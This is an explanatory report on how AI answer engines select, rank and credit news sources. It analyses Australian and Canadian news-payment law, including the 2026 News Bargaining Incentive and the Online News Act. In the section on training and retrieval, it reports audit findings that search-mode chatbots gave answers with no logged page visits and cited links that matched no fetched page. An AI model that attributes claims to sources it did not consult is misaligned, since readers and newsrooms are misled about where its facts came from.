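# How AI answer engines should select, weight and credit news sources

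## How an AI answer engine turns news reports into an answer

An AI answer engine searches for documents and writes an answer from them, instead of only listing links. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, and Google does it in AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results. A reader who asks about this morning's news gets an answer based largely on reporters' work and may never open their articles.

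Anyone who builds, audits or regulates an AI answer engine has to decide which news sources it should use, how much weight each should carry, and what credit the newsrooms should get. Different people make these decisions at different points in the software, often without seeing them as editorial choices.

Fairly few people use AI chatbots for news so far. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, based its yearly *Digital News Report* on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest group and 5% in the oldest. A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable,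 so some readers already rely on chatbots to help weigh sources.

Australia's figures are similar. The University of Canberra's *Influencers and AI Win Young Audiences as Their News Interest Climbs* (2026) reports that 9% of a sample of 2,025 people get news from chatbots, up three points from the year before, as do 16% of under-25s. Use may be higher among children. Western Sydney University's *Young Australians are getting news from AI as often as news websites* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 Australians aged 10 to 17, which found that they get news from AI as often as from news websites. The Reuters Institute's figures probably understate how many people read AI-written news, because they cover chatbots but not the summaries that appear automatically above search results.

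In the Oxford survey, just 4% of respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, but only 9% of people in the 27 markets these figures cover ask chatbots about news, so roughly four in ten of those users say they click through often. People often misreport their own habits, so the true rate could be much lower.

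### Training and retrieval

A language model can answer a question from what it learned in training, when software adjusted billions of numerical parameters to fit a huge body of text. It can also work from documents that a search system has just fetched for that question, a step called retrieval. Google calls this second method "retrieval-augmented generation" or "grounding".

Only answers from retrieval can carry reliable links. Training leaves no record of which documents a model learned a fact from, even if the fact appeared in four hundred news reports. The model can still write a plausible web address, because its training text contained many, but that address is a guess. With retrieval, the document is in the model's input next to its web address, and ordinary software can carry the address through to the finished answer. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, which developers use to give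 the company's Claude models access to the web, returns the address and title of each cited page with up to 150 characters of the passage. Such a link establishes that the system fetched the page, but the page may not support the sentence.

It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of answer an engine has given. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave to real users in March and April 2025. Although every model was in search mode, the logs recorded no page visit for 15.6% of all answers and 34% of those from Google's Gemini. For OpenAI's GPT-4o models, 7% of the links matched nothing in the search log, which could mean that OpenAI removed too much from the log or that the model was citing from memory. The questions ranged well beyond news, and the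 percentages have probably changed because the models are now old, but an auditor without the full log would still find it hard to tell the kinds of answer apart.

A model can't reliably answer questions about fresh news from its training alone. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, all drawn from BBC News stories of the same day. When the researchers switched off web search for the US and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. That is still above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, because many stories continue older ones and a model can often infer the latest development. But a reader who wants today's news from a chatbot depends almost entirely on what the search step retrieves.

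### Three kinds of product

A standalone chatbot answers from training alone. A chatbot with search, such as ChatGPT or Claude in their current forms, sometimes searches and sometimes doesn't. An AI summary inside a search engine, such as an AI Overview, appears on a results page next to the ordinary links. (The Reuters Institute uses "standalone" more loosely, for any chatbot outside a search engine.)

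In a chatbot with search, the model decides whether to search, within limits that the developer sets. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for information such as recent events and current prices, and answers directly when a question concerns established facts. A search engine has already run a search, so the remaining decision is whether to add a summary. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that an AI Overview appears only when Google's systems judge that it adds something to the ordinary results. The Reuters Institute notes that Google also withholds AI Overviews from some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a row of original reports instead.

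The difference matters in law because legislators wrote the first news payment laws with search engines and social networks in mind. An AI Overview appears on a search engine's page, so a law about search may well cover it. A chatbot that answers from memory ranks no pages and shows no articles, and current disputes about it usually concern copying during training. Chatbots with search fall somewhere in between, and whether a law covers them depends largely on how it defines a search service.

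### One question, step by step

Suzgun and colleagues give the example of someone in India asking a chatbot, in Hindi, what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had just reported 7%, while English-language maritime sources give 10–12% for a different scope and period.

The first hazard is that a model could answer from its training and never search for the new report, because the question sounds like one about an established fact.

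**Crawling or a licensed feed.** The article can only turn up if a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, has already collected it, or if the publisher supplies it directly. Publishers list the crawlers they refuse in a file named robots.txt, and the AI company decides whether to obey that file and which publishers to pay for a feed. OpenAI runs one crawler for search and another for training, so a newsroom can admit the first and refuse the second. A third OpenAI agent fetches a page when a user's request calls for it, and the company warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to those fetches. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* named the Associated Press, Reuters, Le Monde and News Corp among its publisher partners in October 2024, and described a service that combined partners' material with results from outside search companies.

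These arrangements strongly affect which outlets an answer engine cites. The BBC enforces its robots.txt restrictions and has threatened legal action over scraping. Every question in the February 2026 test came from a BBC story, yet Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, while xAI's Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. The researchers think the gap reflects which companies respect the BBC's wishes at least as much as skill at searching. So our reader's chatbot may have lost access to the Hindi article before the conversation began.

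**The index.** The search provider stores what it has collected in an index, the database that searches run against. It decides how quickly to add new reports and how well to cover each language. For Google's AI features, a page must be in the index and eligible to appear with a text snippet, and the site must not have opted out through Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Google promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, when it began testing the opt-out, that using it would not affect a site's ranking elsewhere. Publishers have less control over how well the index covers their language. All six chatbots in the BBC test did worst in Hindi, with 79% accuracy against 89–91% elsewhere, and Suzgun and colleagues list poor indexing of text in Devanagari, the Hindi script, among the likely causes. The BBC's Hindi questions also leaned towards local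 stories, which are hard in any language, but this explains only part of the gap.

The model turns the reader's question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and then send a narrower query about one drug. It may also use the reader's approximate location and saved memories. Google's version, query fan-out, sends several related searches at once.

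The wording of the search query affects which news reports the engine finds. A query in English will mostly bring back English pages, and one without a date will favour older, well-established pages. In the sailors case the chatbot ended up with English sources, but outsiders can't tell whether the rewriting or the ranking was the cause. The researchers also ran their tests from servers in the United States, which may have tilted the results towards English. Developers can inspect part of this process, because Google gives them the queries that Gemini ran for their applications.

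**Retrieval.** The search provider then fetches candidate pages, balancing quality against speed. In a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, a US court found in September 2025 that Google grounds its Gemini models with a system called FastSearch, which is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but produces lower-quality results. A newsroom that ranks well in ordinary search may therefore rank differently in the results Gemini uses. Google's guidance to site owners says that AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, rely on its core ranking systems.

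**Re-ranking.** A second pass sorts the candidates and drops the weak ones. OpenAI discloses only that ChatGPT ranks results on several factors meant to bring up relevant and reliable information. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude itself writes and runs code that filters the results before it reads them. Developers can also supply a list of permitted or blocked websites, a crude form of weighting that either includes or excludes an outlet entirely.

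**Assembling the source set.** The source set is the group of documents given to the model. The product designer largely controls its size by setting how much text to pass along. In the 2025 logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, the median answer from Perplexity's Sonar models listed ten pages and the median from GPT-4o listed two, although OpenAI may have disclosed only part of what its models read. If an answer draws on only two pages, it matters a lot whether the second is independent reporting or a rewrite of the first.

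**Writing.** The model picks which figure to use when documents disagree, and whether to give the outlet a named credit, meaning its name in the text that the reader sees. These choices affect accuracy less than one might expect. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them the system had found nothing adequate, in 32.7% it had found a related page with different details, and in only 3.3% it had misread the right page. The sailors question belongs in the second group, because the model took the 10–12% figure from its source. The split between search errors and model errors is approximate, since the three models sorting the answers agreed unanimously on only about half the cases, and the answering model also takes part in the search.

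**Attaching links.** Finally, software ties web addresses to stretches of the answer. Google's interface marks where each cited stretch begins and ends, and leaves the display to the developer. An application can drop the links, and readers then can't see which newsroom's report supplied a fact. Even when links appear, they are an incomplete record of the pages visited. Sonar typically visited about ten relevant pages and cited three or four.

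Because so many parties make these decisions, companies rely on the press to different degrees. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that news sites made up 18–20% of the citations from four OpenAI models and about 7% of those from three Perplexity models. Perplexity still cites more news per answer because it attaches far more links overall. Dividing the same counts by the number of answers gives 0.6 to 0.8 news links per answer for Perplexity and about 0.35 for OpenAI. Products from a single company can also differ. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit by Grossman and colleagues that found little overlap between the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini.

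### News bargaining codes

A news bargaining code is a law that makes large platforms negotiate payment with news publishers, usually with arbitration if talks fail. Governments introduced these codes because they thought publishers had much less bargaining power than platforms. Advertising money that once paid for reporting had moved to search engines and social networks, and publishers relied on those same companies to reach readers, so no single newspaper could credibly threaten to walk away. A code requires platforms to bargain anyway, and the prospect of arbitration gives both sides a reason to make a sensible offer. Platforms usually reply that they already send publishers readers for free.

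That reply is weaker when the answer itself satisfies the reader, as publishers fear it will. Governments have not settled whether a law built for links should cover answer engines. In August 2026 Australia's assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said that AI had been "consciously separated" from the government's new charge on platforms that fail to strike deals with publishers, as PIJI's *Final News Bargaining Incentive draft leaves room for improvement* (2026) reported. (PIJI, the Public Interest Journalism Initiative, is an Australian body that campaigns for journalism funding.) He reasoned that the charge covers platforms that share news in its existing form, while AI that uses news to make something new is the subject of a separate process. Google's results page now often combines the two uses, with a summary at the top and the articles underneath.

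## What Australian law requires: the 2021 bargaining code and the 2026 charge

Australia has passed two laws to make large platforms pay for news, and neither currently requires an answer engine to use, rank or credit reporting in a particular way. The News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code of 2021 contains duties of that kind, but they apply only to platforms designated by a minister, and no platform has been designated. The News Bargaining Incentive, which took effect in August 2026, applies to the largest search and social media companies, but its obligations are only financial.

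### The 2021 code

Parliament inserted the bargaining code into the Competition and Consumer Act 2010 as Part IVBA (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021). To register with the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, a news business needs annual revenue above A$150,000 and must pass tests on its content, Australian audience and professional standards. The minister designates the platforms, but must first consider whether the company has much more bargaining power than Australian news businesses and whether it already contributes significantly to the news industry through deals. A platform may therefore be able to avoid designation by signing deals early.

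Three of the duties that follow designation bear directly on how an answer engine treats news.

**Notice of algorithm changes.** A designated platform must give registered news businesses 14 days' notice of a planned change that is meant to alter how it distributes content and is likely to have a significant effect on referral traffic (readers who reach news sites by clicking links). If the change concerns a matter of urgent public interest, the platform can give notice up to 48 hours afterwards. The referral test suits lists of links better than answer engines. An answer engine could stop using an outlet's reports and cause only a small fall in clicks, because few of the engine's users click through to news sites.

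**Equal treatment.** The platform must not favour or penalise outlets in crawling, indexing or distribution because of their part in the code. Dearman and Pyburne call this "non-differentiation" in *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Bill*, the Parliamentary Library's guide for members. The platform may still rank one outlet above another for relevance or quality, but it would not be allowed to demote a newspaper for asking for payment.

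**Original news.** The platform must publish a proposal for recognising original news content when distributing it. The code doesn't specify the form of recognition, so a higher ranking, a label or a named credit might all qualify. This requirement is the closest either law comes to a duty to credit the originating newsroom.

The rest of the code concerns payment. Once a registered business asks to bargain, both sides must do so in good faith. ACCC (2021), a slide presentation by Australia's competition regulator, lists several ways to make bargaining cheaper for small publishers. They can bargain as a group or accept a standard offer that the platform makes to many outlets. The two sides can also make a private deal and agree that the code's arbitration rules won't apply between them.

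If bargaining and then mediation fail, a panel decides the payment by final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one figure, and the panel must normally accept one of them rather than choose a figure in between. The panel weighs what each side gains from having the news on the platform, what each spends, and whether the payment would unduly burden the platform. Suppose a publisher asks for A$30 million, the platform offers A$5 million and the panel thinks A$12 million would be fair. The platform's figure is closer, so it will probably win, and the publisher would have done better to ask for A$15 million. Each side therefore has a reason to submit a moderate figure, and many will settle before the panel meets.

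No panel has ever sat, because no minister has designated a platform. IPwars' *Australia's proposed Media bargaining incentive* (2026) loosely describes Google, Facebook and TikTok as designated. Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, signed deals with publishers in 2021 to avoid designation. Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator when it designed the code, wrote in The Guardian that publishers had received around A$1 billion in total. That fits the A$200–250 million a year given in *Australian laws to make tech companies pay for news will help*.

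The code's weakness was that its duties apply only to news that a platform makes available, so a platform could avoid them by removing news. Facebook had shown that it was willing to do this in February 2021, when it blocked news in Australia for about a week while Parliament debated the code. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. The government could have designated Meta under the code, but Meta could then have removed news again, as it had already done in Canada, and owed nothing. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* (2026) gives this as the limitation that the new scheme addresses.

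The code is still law, and the minister can designate services other than search engines and social networks. Under Part IVBA, a service makes news available if it reproduces an article, shows an extract or links to one. The minister could therefore probably designate a chatbot that links to news reports, although its owner could avoid the code in the same way as Meta, by refusing to show news.

### The 2026 charge

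Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive on 20 August 2026. According to the Australian Taxation Office, it commenced on 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year.

According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), a corporate group is liable for the charge if it runs a social media service with more than 5 million average monthly users in Australia, or a search service with more than 10 million, and also earns more than A$250 million a year from Australian digital advertising on those services. *Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news* (Maguire, 2026) names Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn as the companies likely to qualify. Neither test depends on whether the service carries news, so a company can no longer avoid the charge by removing news.

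The charge rate is 2.75%. Reports give different figures because the government changed the rate, as the technology trade association CCIA explains in *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026). The April draft set it at 2.25% of a group's total Australian revenue. The bill of 13 August charged 2.5% on advertising revenue alone, and a government amendment on 20 August raised that to 2.75%. Articles that give 2.5% describe the bill before the amendment. The law firm JWS (2026), summarising the bills as both Houses passed them, gives 2.75% as the rate in the Charge Bill, now the Charge Act.

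The charge is based on advertising revenue from two years earlier, so the 2026–27 charge depends on 2024–25 revenue. A platform can reduce it by paying registered news businesses, either to support their news production or in connection with showing their news online. Each dollar paid to a larger publisher reduces the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar paid to a small or medium publisher (turnover of up to about A$50 million) reduces it by A$2. To claim any reduction, the platform must have new spending with at least eight separate news groups that year.

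A platform with A$2 billion of Australian advertising revenue in the relevant year would face a charge of 2.75%, or A$55 million. Deals with larger publishers count at 1.5 times their value, so A$36.7 million of them would cancel the whole charge. The table compares the platform's choices, in millions of Australian dollars.

| Deals in the year | Paid to publishers | Charge still owed | Total cost |
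|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Eight larger news groups | 36.7 | 0 | 36.7 |
| Eight small or medium news groups | 27.5 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Seven larger news groups | 36.7 | 55 | 91.7 |

The last row shows how much the eighth deal matters. A platform that stops at seven loses the entire offset and can't carry that year's spending forward. A platform that meets the minimum and overspends can carry the excess into later years. The difference between paying publishers and paying the charge is also wider after tax, because companies can usually deduct payments to suppliers but can't deduct the charge.

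Spending with any one news group, after the uplift, is capped at 25% of the charge, however many contracts the two sides sign. In the example the cap is A$13.75 million, which the platform reaches by paying a larger group A$9.2 million. Four such deals would cancel the charge. KPMG and JWS describe no minimum size for a deal, so the platform could apparently fill the other four places with very small ones. The government had briefly cut the cap to 17%, which would have required at least six substantial deals. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that the cap went back to 25% after Nine and News Corp, two of the largest publishers, argued that the lower cap undervalued the businesses employing the most journalists.

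Ministers would like the charge to raise no money. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, said in ABC Radio National's *Interview with Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino on RN Breakfast* (2026) that the design means "it won't raise any payments", because platforms will sign deals instead. In August, before the final rate rise, he gave PIJI's readers very rough estimates of A$200–250 million a year for the media if platforms sign deals and A$350–400 million if they pay the charge. Most platforms would save money by signing. But Scott Purcell, co-founder of the online magazine Man of Many, doubts that price will decide whether platforms sign, since none would trade "a global precedent for a discount here". A company that expects other countries to copy the charge could reasonably pay more in Australia to avoid conceding that it should pay for news.

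### Which AI products count as search services

The charge applies to an answer engine only if it is part of a search or social media service. As JWS describes the Act, a search service is a search engine that lets people search the internet broadly, not just a limited database or the prices of particular goods. The definition excludes services that solely or primarily use large language models, but still covers those that use them only to summarise or interpret results.

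The Act clearly doesn't cover a chatbot that answers from training alone, because it searches nothing. Chatbots that sometimes search the web are harder to place. KPMG reads the exclusion as covering stand-alone services that generate answers without an underlying internet search, so it could be argued that ChatGPT is covered when it does search. But the statutory test depends on what the service primarily uses, and a product that most people would describe as a language model with a search tool probably still isn't covered. The Act leaves open whether to judge primary use by the share of questions that trigger a search, the computing involved or what the user sees.

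The revenue test may matter more than the definition. To be charged, a chatbot company would also need more than A$250 million a year in Australian advertising revenue. A company funded by subscriptions would therefore owe nothing, even if Parliament deleted the words about language models and its product counted as a search engine.

Google Search remains in scope when an AI summary appears above the results, since AI Overviews summarise the results of a search engine. Advertising revenue from the results page counts towards the charge whether or not a summary appears there. But the charge doesn't rise when summaries use more news, and publishers gain no claim to payment when a summary uses their articles. Fees for this use can probably count towards the offset, because they are paid in connection with news that Google shows online. It is more doubtful that a fee purely for training would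 count. Training makes nothing public, so Google would have to argue that the money supports news production.

**A conversational search mode.** Google's AI Mode is the least certain of the three. If it is a feature of Google Search, the service as a whole still looks like a search engine, and the advertising revenue from AI Mode belongs in the base. If it is a separate service, a language model writes nearly everything the user reads, which points towards exclusion. Google describes AI Mode as a product that runs many searches and interprets them, and could normally be expected to use that description to answer the second view. Here, though, the description would cost Google money, because it would help the tax office argue that AI Mode is search.

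Whether AI Mode is separate from Google Search matters more as people move from lists of links to conversations. If it is separate, each user who switches takes advertising revenue out of the base. If it is not, Google Search as a whole may one day "primarily" use language models. The Law Council of Australia's *News bargaining incentive* (2025) raised this kind of problem before the draft appeared, objecting that fixed definitions of search and social media were unnecessarily rigid and would miss future changes in the market. The Commissioner of Taxation, who assesses each company's return, will probably have to settle the matter first. He can also disregard a scheme whose main purpose or principal effect is to reduce the charge, so splitting off an AI product for that reason would be risky.

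### How the charge money reaches newsrooms

The government keeps none of the money platforms pay. A companion law, the News Journalism Payments Act 2026, distributes it by a formula that the Centre for Media Transition at the University of Technology Sydney (2026) explains. Australian Associated Press, the national newswire, receives 5%, and another 5% funds grants for organisations with revenue under A$150,000, which are too small to register. The other 90% goes to registered publishers in proportion to their editorial staff.

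The count covers full-time-equivalent workers, including eligible freelancers, who mainly discover, investigate, verify, record or report core news, or who exercise editorial control over it. Core news means public affairs and current events of significance to Australians. Presenters, anchors, narrators and opinion writers don't count. Each worker counts as 1.2 workers at businesses with revenue under A$50 million, at regional or remote outlets, and at outlets serving diverse communities.

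Suppose platforms pay A$100 million and only two publishers apply, a national group with 910 eligible workers and a large regional group with 75. The regional group's 75 workers count as 90, so the total is 1,000. After the 10% deduction, A$90 million remains, so the national group receives A$81.9 million and the regional group A$8.1 million. That is A$90,000 for each national worker and A$108,000 for each regional one.

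Publishers must undertake to maintain their staff numbers during the following year, although the department can excuse a shortfall outside their control. A publisher can sign a deal with a platform and also take a share of the fund, despite objections in several submissions. UTS expects the first year's fund to be substantial, because the charge applies retrospectively to a period when some platforms had stopped making qualifying deals. After that, the fund could be hundreds of millions of dollars a year or nothing, depending on what the platforms choose.

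Headcount is a sensible measure if the aim is to keep reporters employed. It is much harder to inflate than page views and doesn't reward sensational stories. It also removes the need to record which articles a platform used. A newsroom whose reporting appears in thousands of AI answers receives the same amount as a newsroom of equal size that no answer engine has ever cited.

### The industry's objection

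Technology companies object to the whole scheme, whether or not it covers AI. CCIA calls it a transfer from foreign, mostly American, companies to Australian ones. It argues that because the charge applies even to platforms that carry no news, the charge has no real connection to any benefit they get from journalism. The association also argues that the offset breaches the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States, which forbids governments from making advantages such as tax relief conditional on buying domestic content. It wants Australia to repeal the law and the US government to prepare trade measures.

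CCIA is right that the charge has no direct link to the use of news. The government designed it that way because Meta's threat to withdraw news had made the older, use-based system unenforceable. Any scheme that applies only to platforms that choose to carry news lets them avoid it by dropping news. The trade argument is more serious, since the offset does reward spending on Australian publishers specifically, and only a ruling or a negotiated settlement would resolve it. UTS's researchers preferred a simpler tax on platforms with no deal-making, and suspect that American objections helped produce the more complicated design.

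Smaller publishers have a different complaint. Lawrence Gibbons of the Public Interest Publishers Alliance told PIJI that platforms could meet their obligations through a few deals with major companies. His group asked for small and medium publishers to be guaranteed 25% of all funds from deals and charges. Parliament raised the minimum number of deals from six to eight but did not include the guarantee.

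### The dispute over AI companies

The government has given two reasons for leaving AI companies out. The first is that copyright policy is the better route for AI, and Mulino expects the separate process he has described to produce fair outcomes. The second is market power. In a statement released with the transcript of Mulino's radio interview, the government said the scheme is for search and social media platforms that are "unavoidable trading partners" for news publishers, and therefore needs a narrow scope.

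Both reasons have some force. A publisher has a stronger legal position against an AI company that copies its articles than against a search engine that links to them. The government has also ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let companies train on copyrighted work without permission, so publishers have rights they can license. Chatbots also have less market power over newspapers because they send them few readers, whereas a newspaper that leaves Google Search may lose a large part of its audience.

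But copyright protects how a reporter wrote a story, not the facts in it. An answer engine that reads an article and restates its findings in new words may infringe little or nothing, depending on what it copied along the way. A publisher also gains little protection by refusing, since the engine can take the same facts from another outlet's rewrite. The newsroom that paid for the investigation then gets no fee and no readers. These problems come more from retrieval than from training, so copyright reform aimed at training would leave most of them in place.

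*ABC and SBS want AI firms to pay for news* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two public broadcasters asked Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to extend the incentive to AI companies. The ABC warned that unequal rules would speed up the "cannibalisation" of Australian news, and asked that AI companies follow the same copyright, defamation and privacy rules as media outlets. SBS said that large language models use news without permission, attribution or payment. Anthropic accepted that the broad exception had been ruled out and proposed that companies be allowed to train on material unless its owner opted out through robots.txt. SBS rejected this as unworkable. In May, an academic commentary from UTS (2026) had already described the incentive's exclusion of AI providers such as ChatGPT, along with messaging and professional networking services, as highly significant.

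The scheme's scope has already changed once. In April the government defended leaving out LinkedIn, saying it lacked Facebook's market power over publishers. By August it had deleted the exclusion for professional networks to bring LinkedIn in. The government also promised in April to monitor whether the scheme needed changes, so an extension to AI is possible. That would probably require a different revenue base as well as a wider definition, for the reason that applies to subscription chatbots.

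In October the parliamentary committee wrote to the prime minister, chiefly about independent safety checks on AI companies. It also recommended a review of copyright settings, noting that companies were training models overseas on Australian work without paying for it. Its co-chair, Senator Jonno Duniam, said that copyright holders need control over their material as well as compensation (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). The committee's final report followed in November with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, they include payment when creators' work trains AI models, a mechanism to make that easier to enforce, and penalties for companies that don't comply. The article lists no recommendation on the news charge. The government has not yet made any of this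 law, and a right to payment for training would not by itself cover an answer engine that fetches a news article to answer a question but never trains on it.

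## What Canadian law requires: the Online News Act

Unlike Australia's 2021 code, Canada's news payment law, the Online News Act, binds a platform. It has applied to Google Search since 2024, and Google pays about C$100 million a year under it. The Act also bans platforms from treating news outlets unfairly, which could affect how an answer engine chooses its sources. No regulator has decided whether the Act covers chatbots.

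### Which services the Act covers

The *Online News Act* (2023) applies to "digital news intermediaries". These are online communications platforms, including search engines and social media services, that make news content from news outlets available to people in Canada. News content means material in any format that reports on, investigates or explains current issues or events of public interest. A platform makes it available by reproducing any portion of it, or by helping people reach it "by any means", including indexing, aggregating or ranking.

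The Act applies only if there is also a significant imbalance of bargaining power between the platform's operator and news businesses. The factors are the operator's size, its strategic advantage over news businesses and the prominence of its market position. Federal regulations of December 2023 set thresholds for these factors. The operator must have global revenue of at least C$1 billion a year, and the service must operate in a search engine or social media market and reach an average of at least 20 million Canadians a month.

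An operator that meets the test must notify the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the broadcasting and telecoms regulator. Unlike in Australia, no minister has to designate the platform. The CRTC keeps a public list of these operators and can demand information from companies that fail to notify it. In December 2025 the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Sarah Miller* confirmed that Google Search was the only regulated platform.

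### Testing the definitions on a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot searches the web, summarises three Canadian news reports and links to each.

An AI chatbot is probably an "online communications platform", although the Online News Act never defines the term. A member of Parliament complained about this gap in committee, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The Act's definition of a digital news intermediary names search engines and social media only as examples of such platforms, so other services can qualify. The exception for messaging services wouldn't help the chatbot's owner, because it covers services that mainly let people communicate privately with each other, and a chatbot's user is talking to software.

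The chatbot also makes news available, because its links help readers reach articles and any sentence it quotes is a reproduced portion of one. If it removed the links and put everything in its own words, it would be much less clear whether it was still making news available. A publisher could argue that the reporting itself is the content, whatever the wording. The company could reply that it had reproduced no part of the article and given nobody access to it. That reply is at least plausible, so the Act gives AI companies some reason to leave out the links that readers and newsrooms need.

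The market threshold is the biggest obstacle. The largest AI companies easily pass the revenue test, and a popular chatbot could reach 20 million Canadians, about half the population. But the CRTC has not decided whether a chatbot with web search operates in a search engine market. Unlike the Australian charge, the Canadian Act has no exclusion for services that mainly use language models. The cabinet could also settle the question without a new law, because the Act as passed lets it make regulations on the bargaining-power factors.

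AI Overviews are an easier case because they are part of Google Search, which is already regulated. Google's notification to the CRTC named only Google Search, so its separate Gemini chatbot is in the same uncertain position as ChatGPT.

### Bargaining and arbitration

Only a news business that the CRTC has designated as eligible can start the bargaining process. Under the Act, a business usually qualifies by regularly employing at least two journalists in Canada, covering general news and following a code of journalistic ethics. Indigenous outlets, community broadcasters and organisations that already hold a federal journalism tax status can qualify through separate routes.

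The two sides have 90 days to bargain, then 120 days for mediation. If they still disagree, either can ask for final-offer arbitration, which takes up to 45 days, so the whole process can last about eight and a half months. The CRTC's *Framework under the Online News Act (formerly Bill C-18)* (2024) calls for offers by day 15 of arbitration and replies by day 20. A panel of three arbitrators then chooses one side's offer. It must consider what each side added to the news content, what each gains from having that content on the platform, and the imbalance in bargaining power. The panel must reject an offer that would seriously harm the supply of news to Canadians or that conflicts with the Act's aims of fairness and sustainability. If it rejects only one offer, it must accept the other. If it rejects both, the parties can try again.

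Arbitrators can decide only disputes about money. The CRTC counts the length of a deal, audit rights and payment schedules as monetary because they affect what the deal is worth. It generally doesn't count access to audience data or how a platform labels and brands content. A publisher therefore couldn't use arbitration to win a named credit in AI answers. It would have to negotiate for one or complain to the CRTC about unfair treatment.

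If the Act ever covered chatbots, its copyright clauses would let a publisher seek payment for a use that copyright law allows, because exceptions such as fair dealing (the Canadian counterpart of fair use) don't limit what the parties can bargain over. That would partly solve the problem Australian publishers face when an engine lawfully restates their findings. AI companies would benefit too, because a platform isn't liable for copyright infringement in activities covered by an agreement reached through the Act's process. And if a platform already pays for a use under a licence, the publisher can't take that use to mediation or arbitration.

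### The ban on unfair treatment

Section 51 of the Online News Act is the rule most relevant to the daily work of building an answer engine. When a platform makes Canadian news available, it must not unjustly discriminate against an eligible news business, put one at an undue or unreasonable disadvantage, or give undue or unreasonable preference to anyone, including itself. Eligible businesses can complain to the CRTC, which must consider whether the conduct was in the normal course of business, whether it was retaliatory, and whether it fits the Act's purposes.

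Google lobbied against the section. *Canada's News Bargaining Code*, a 2025 history of the law by Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah from McGill University, reports that the company argued the section would stop it from ranking trusted information above lower-quality content. A committee witness quoted on openparliament.ca wanted Parliament to delete the section because it came from telecommunications law and had no relevance to news intermediaries. This objection has some merit, since a telephone company can treat every call alike, but a search engine has to put one result first, and an answer engine may use only two or three sources.

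Still, the words "unjust" and "undue" leave room for ranking by quality. A company that applies a written reliability standard equally to every outlet should have a good defence. Its defence would be weaker if it cited its licensing partners more often because they were partners, and weakest if it dropped a newspaper for demanding payment. These are interpretations of the text, since the CRTC has not ruled on an AI product.

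Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah report that Canada chose this ban instead of requiring notice of algorithm changes, as Australia does, partly because officials feared a trade dispute with the United States. The choice makes enforcement harder because a Canadian publisher gets no warning of a change and has to work out from its own traffic, or by testing the product, that an engine has stopped using its reports. The CRTC can demand information from the platform, but a publisher needs reasonable grounds before it can complain.

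### Google's exemption

The CRTC must exempt a platform from compulsory bargaining if its existing agreements with news businesses meet a list of criteria. The agreements must provide fair compensation, protect journalistic independence and benefit a broad range of outlets, including local, Indigenous and minority-language ones. The 2023 regulations let a platform meet these criteria through a single agreement with one group of publishers. The regulations also set the price for the largest search engine at C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation.

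Google took this route. It held a 60-day open call in early 2024, and more than 600 news businesses with 1,435 outlets responded. It then signed an agreement with the Canadian Journalism Collective, a non-profit formed to distribute the money. The CRTC's *Exemption Order from the Online News Act granted to Google* (2024) took effect on 28 October 2024 and lasts five years.

The Collective divides the money according to how many full-time-equivalent employees each outlet has producing original news for publication online. It proposed counting freelancers at a lower weight, but the CRTC allowed only employees, which makes the count easier to verify but hurts small outlets that rely on freelancers. Australia's fund includes eligible freelancers. The public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, can receive at most 7% and all other broadcasters together at most 30%. The Collective can keep up to 2% for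 its costs. Out of C$100 million, at least C$61 million therefore goes to newspapers and online outlets. Recipients must spend most of the money on producing news. The CRTC also required Google to work with the Collective to admit new members every year.

Canadian Heritage's *Implementing the Online News Act* (2026), a briefing note from the department responsible for the Act, reports that the Collective distributed more than C$96 million to 459 businesses in the first year. The average was about C$209,000 per business, but amounts vary with staff numbers. In January 2026, Google paid C$102 million for the second year. The note puts Canadian online advertising revenue at C$18.4 billion in 2024, nearly 75% of which went to Google and Facebook.

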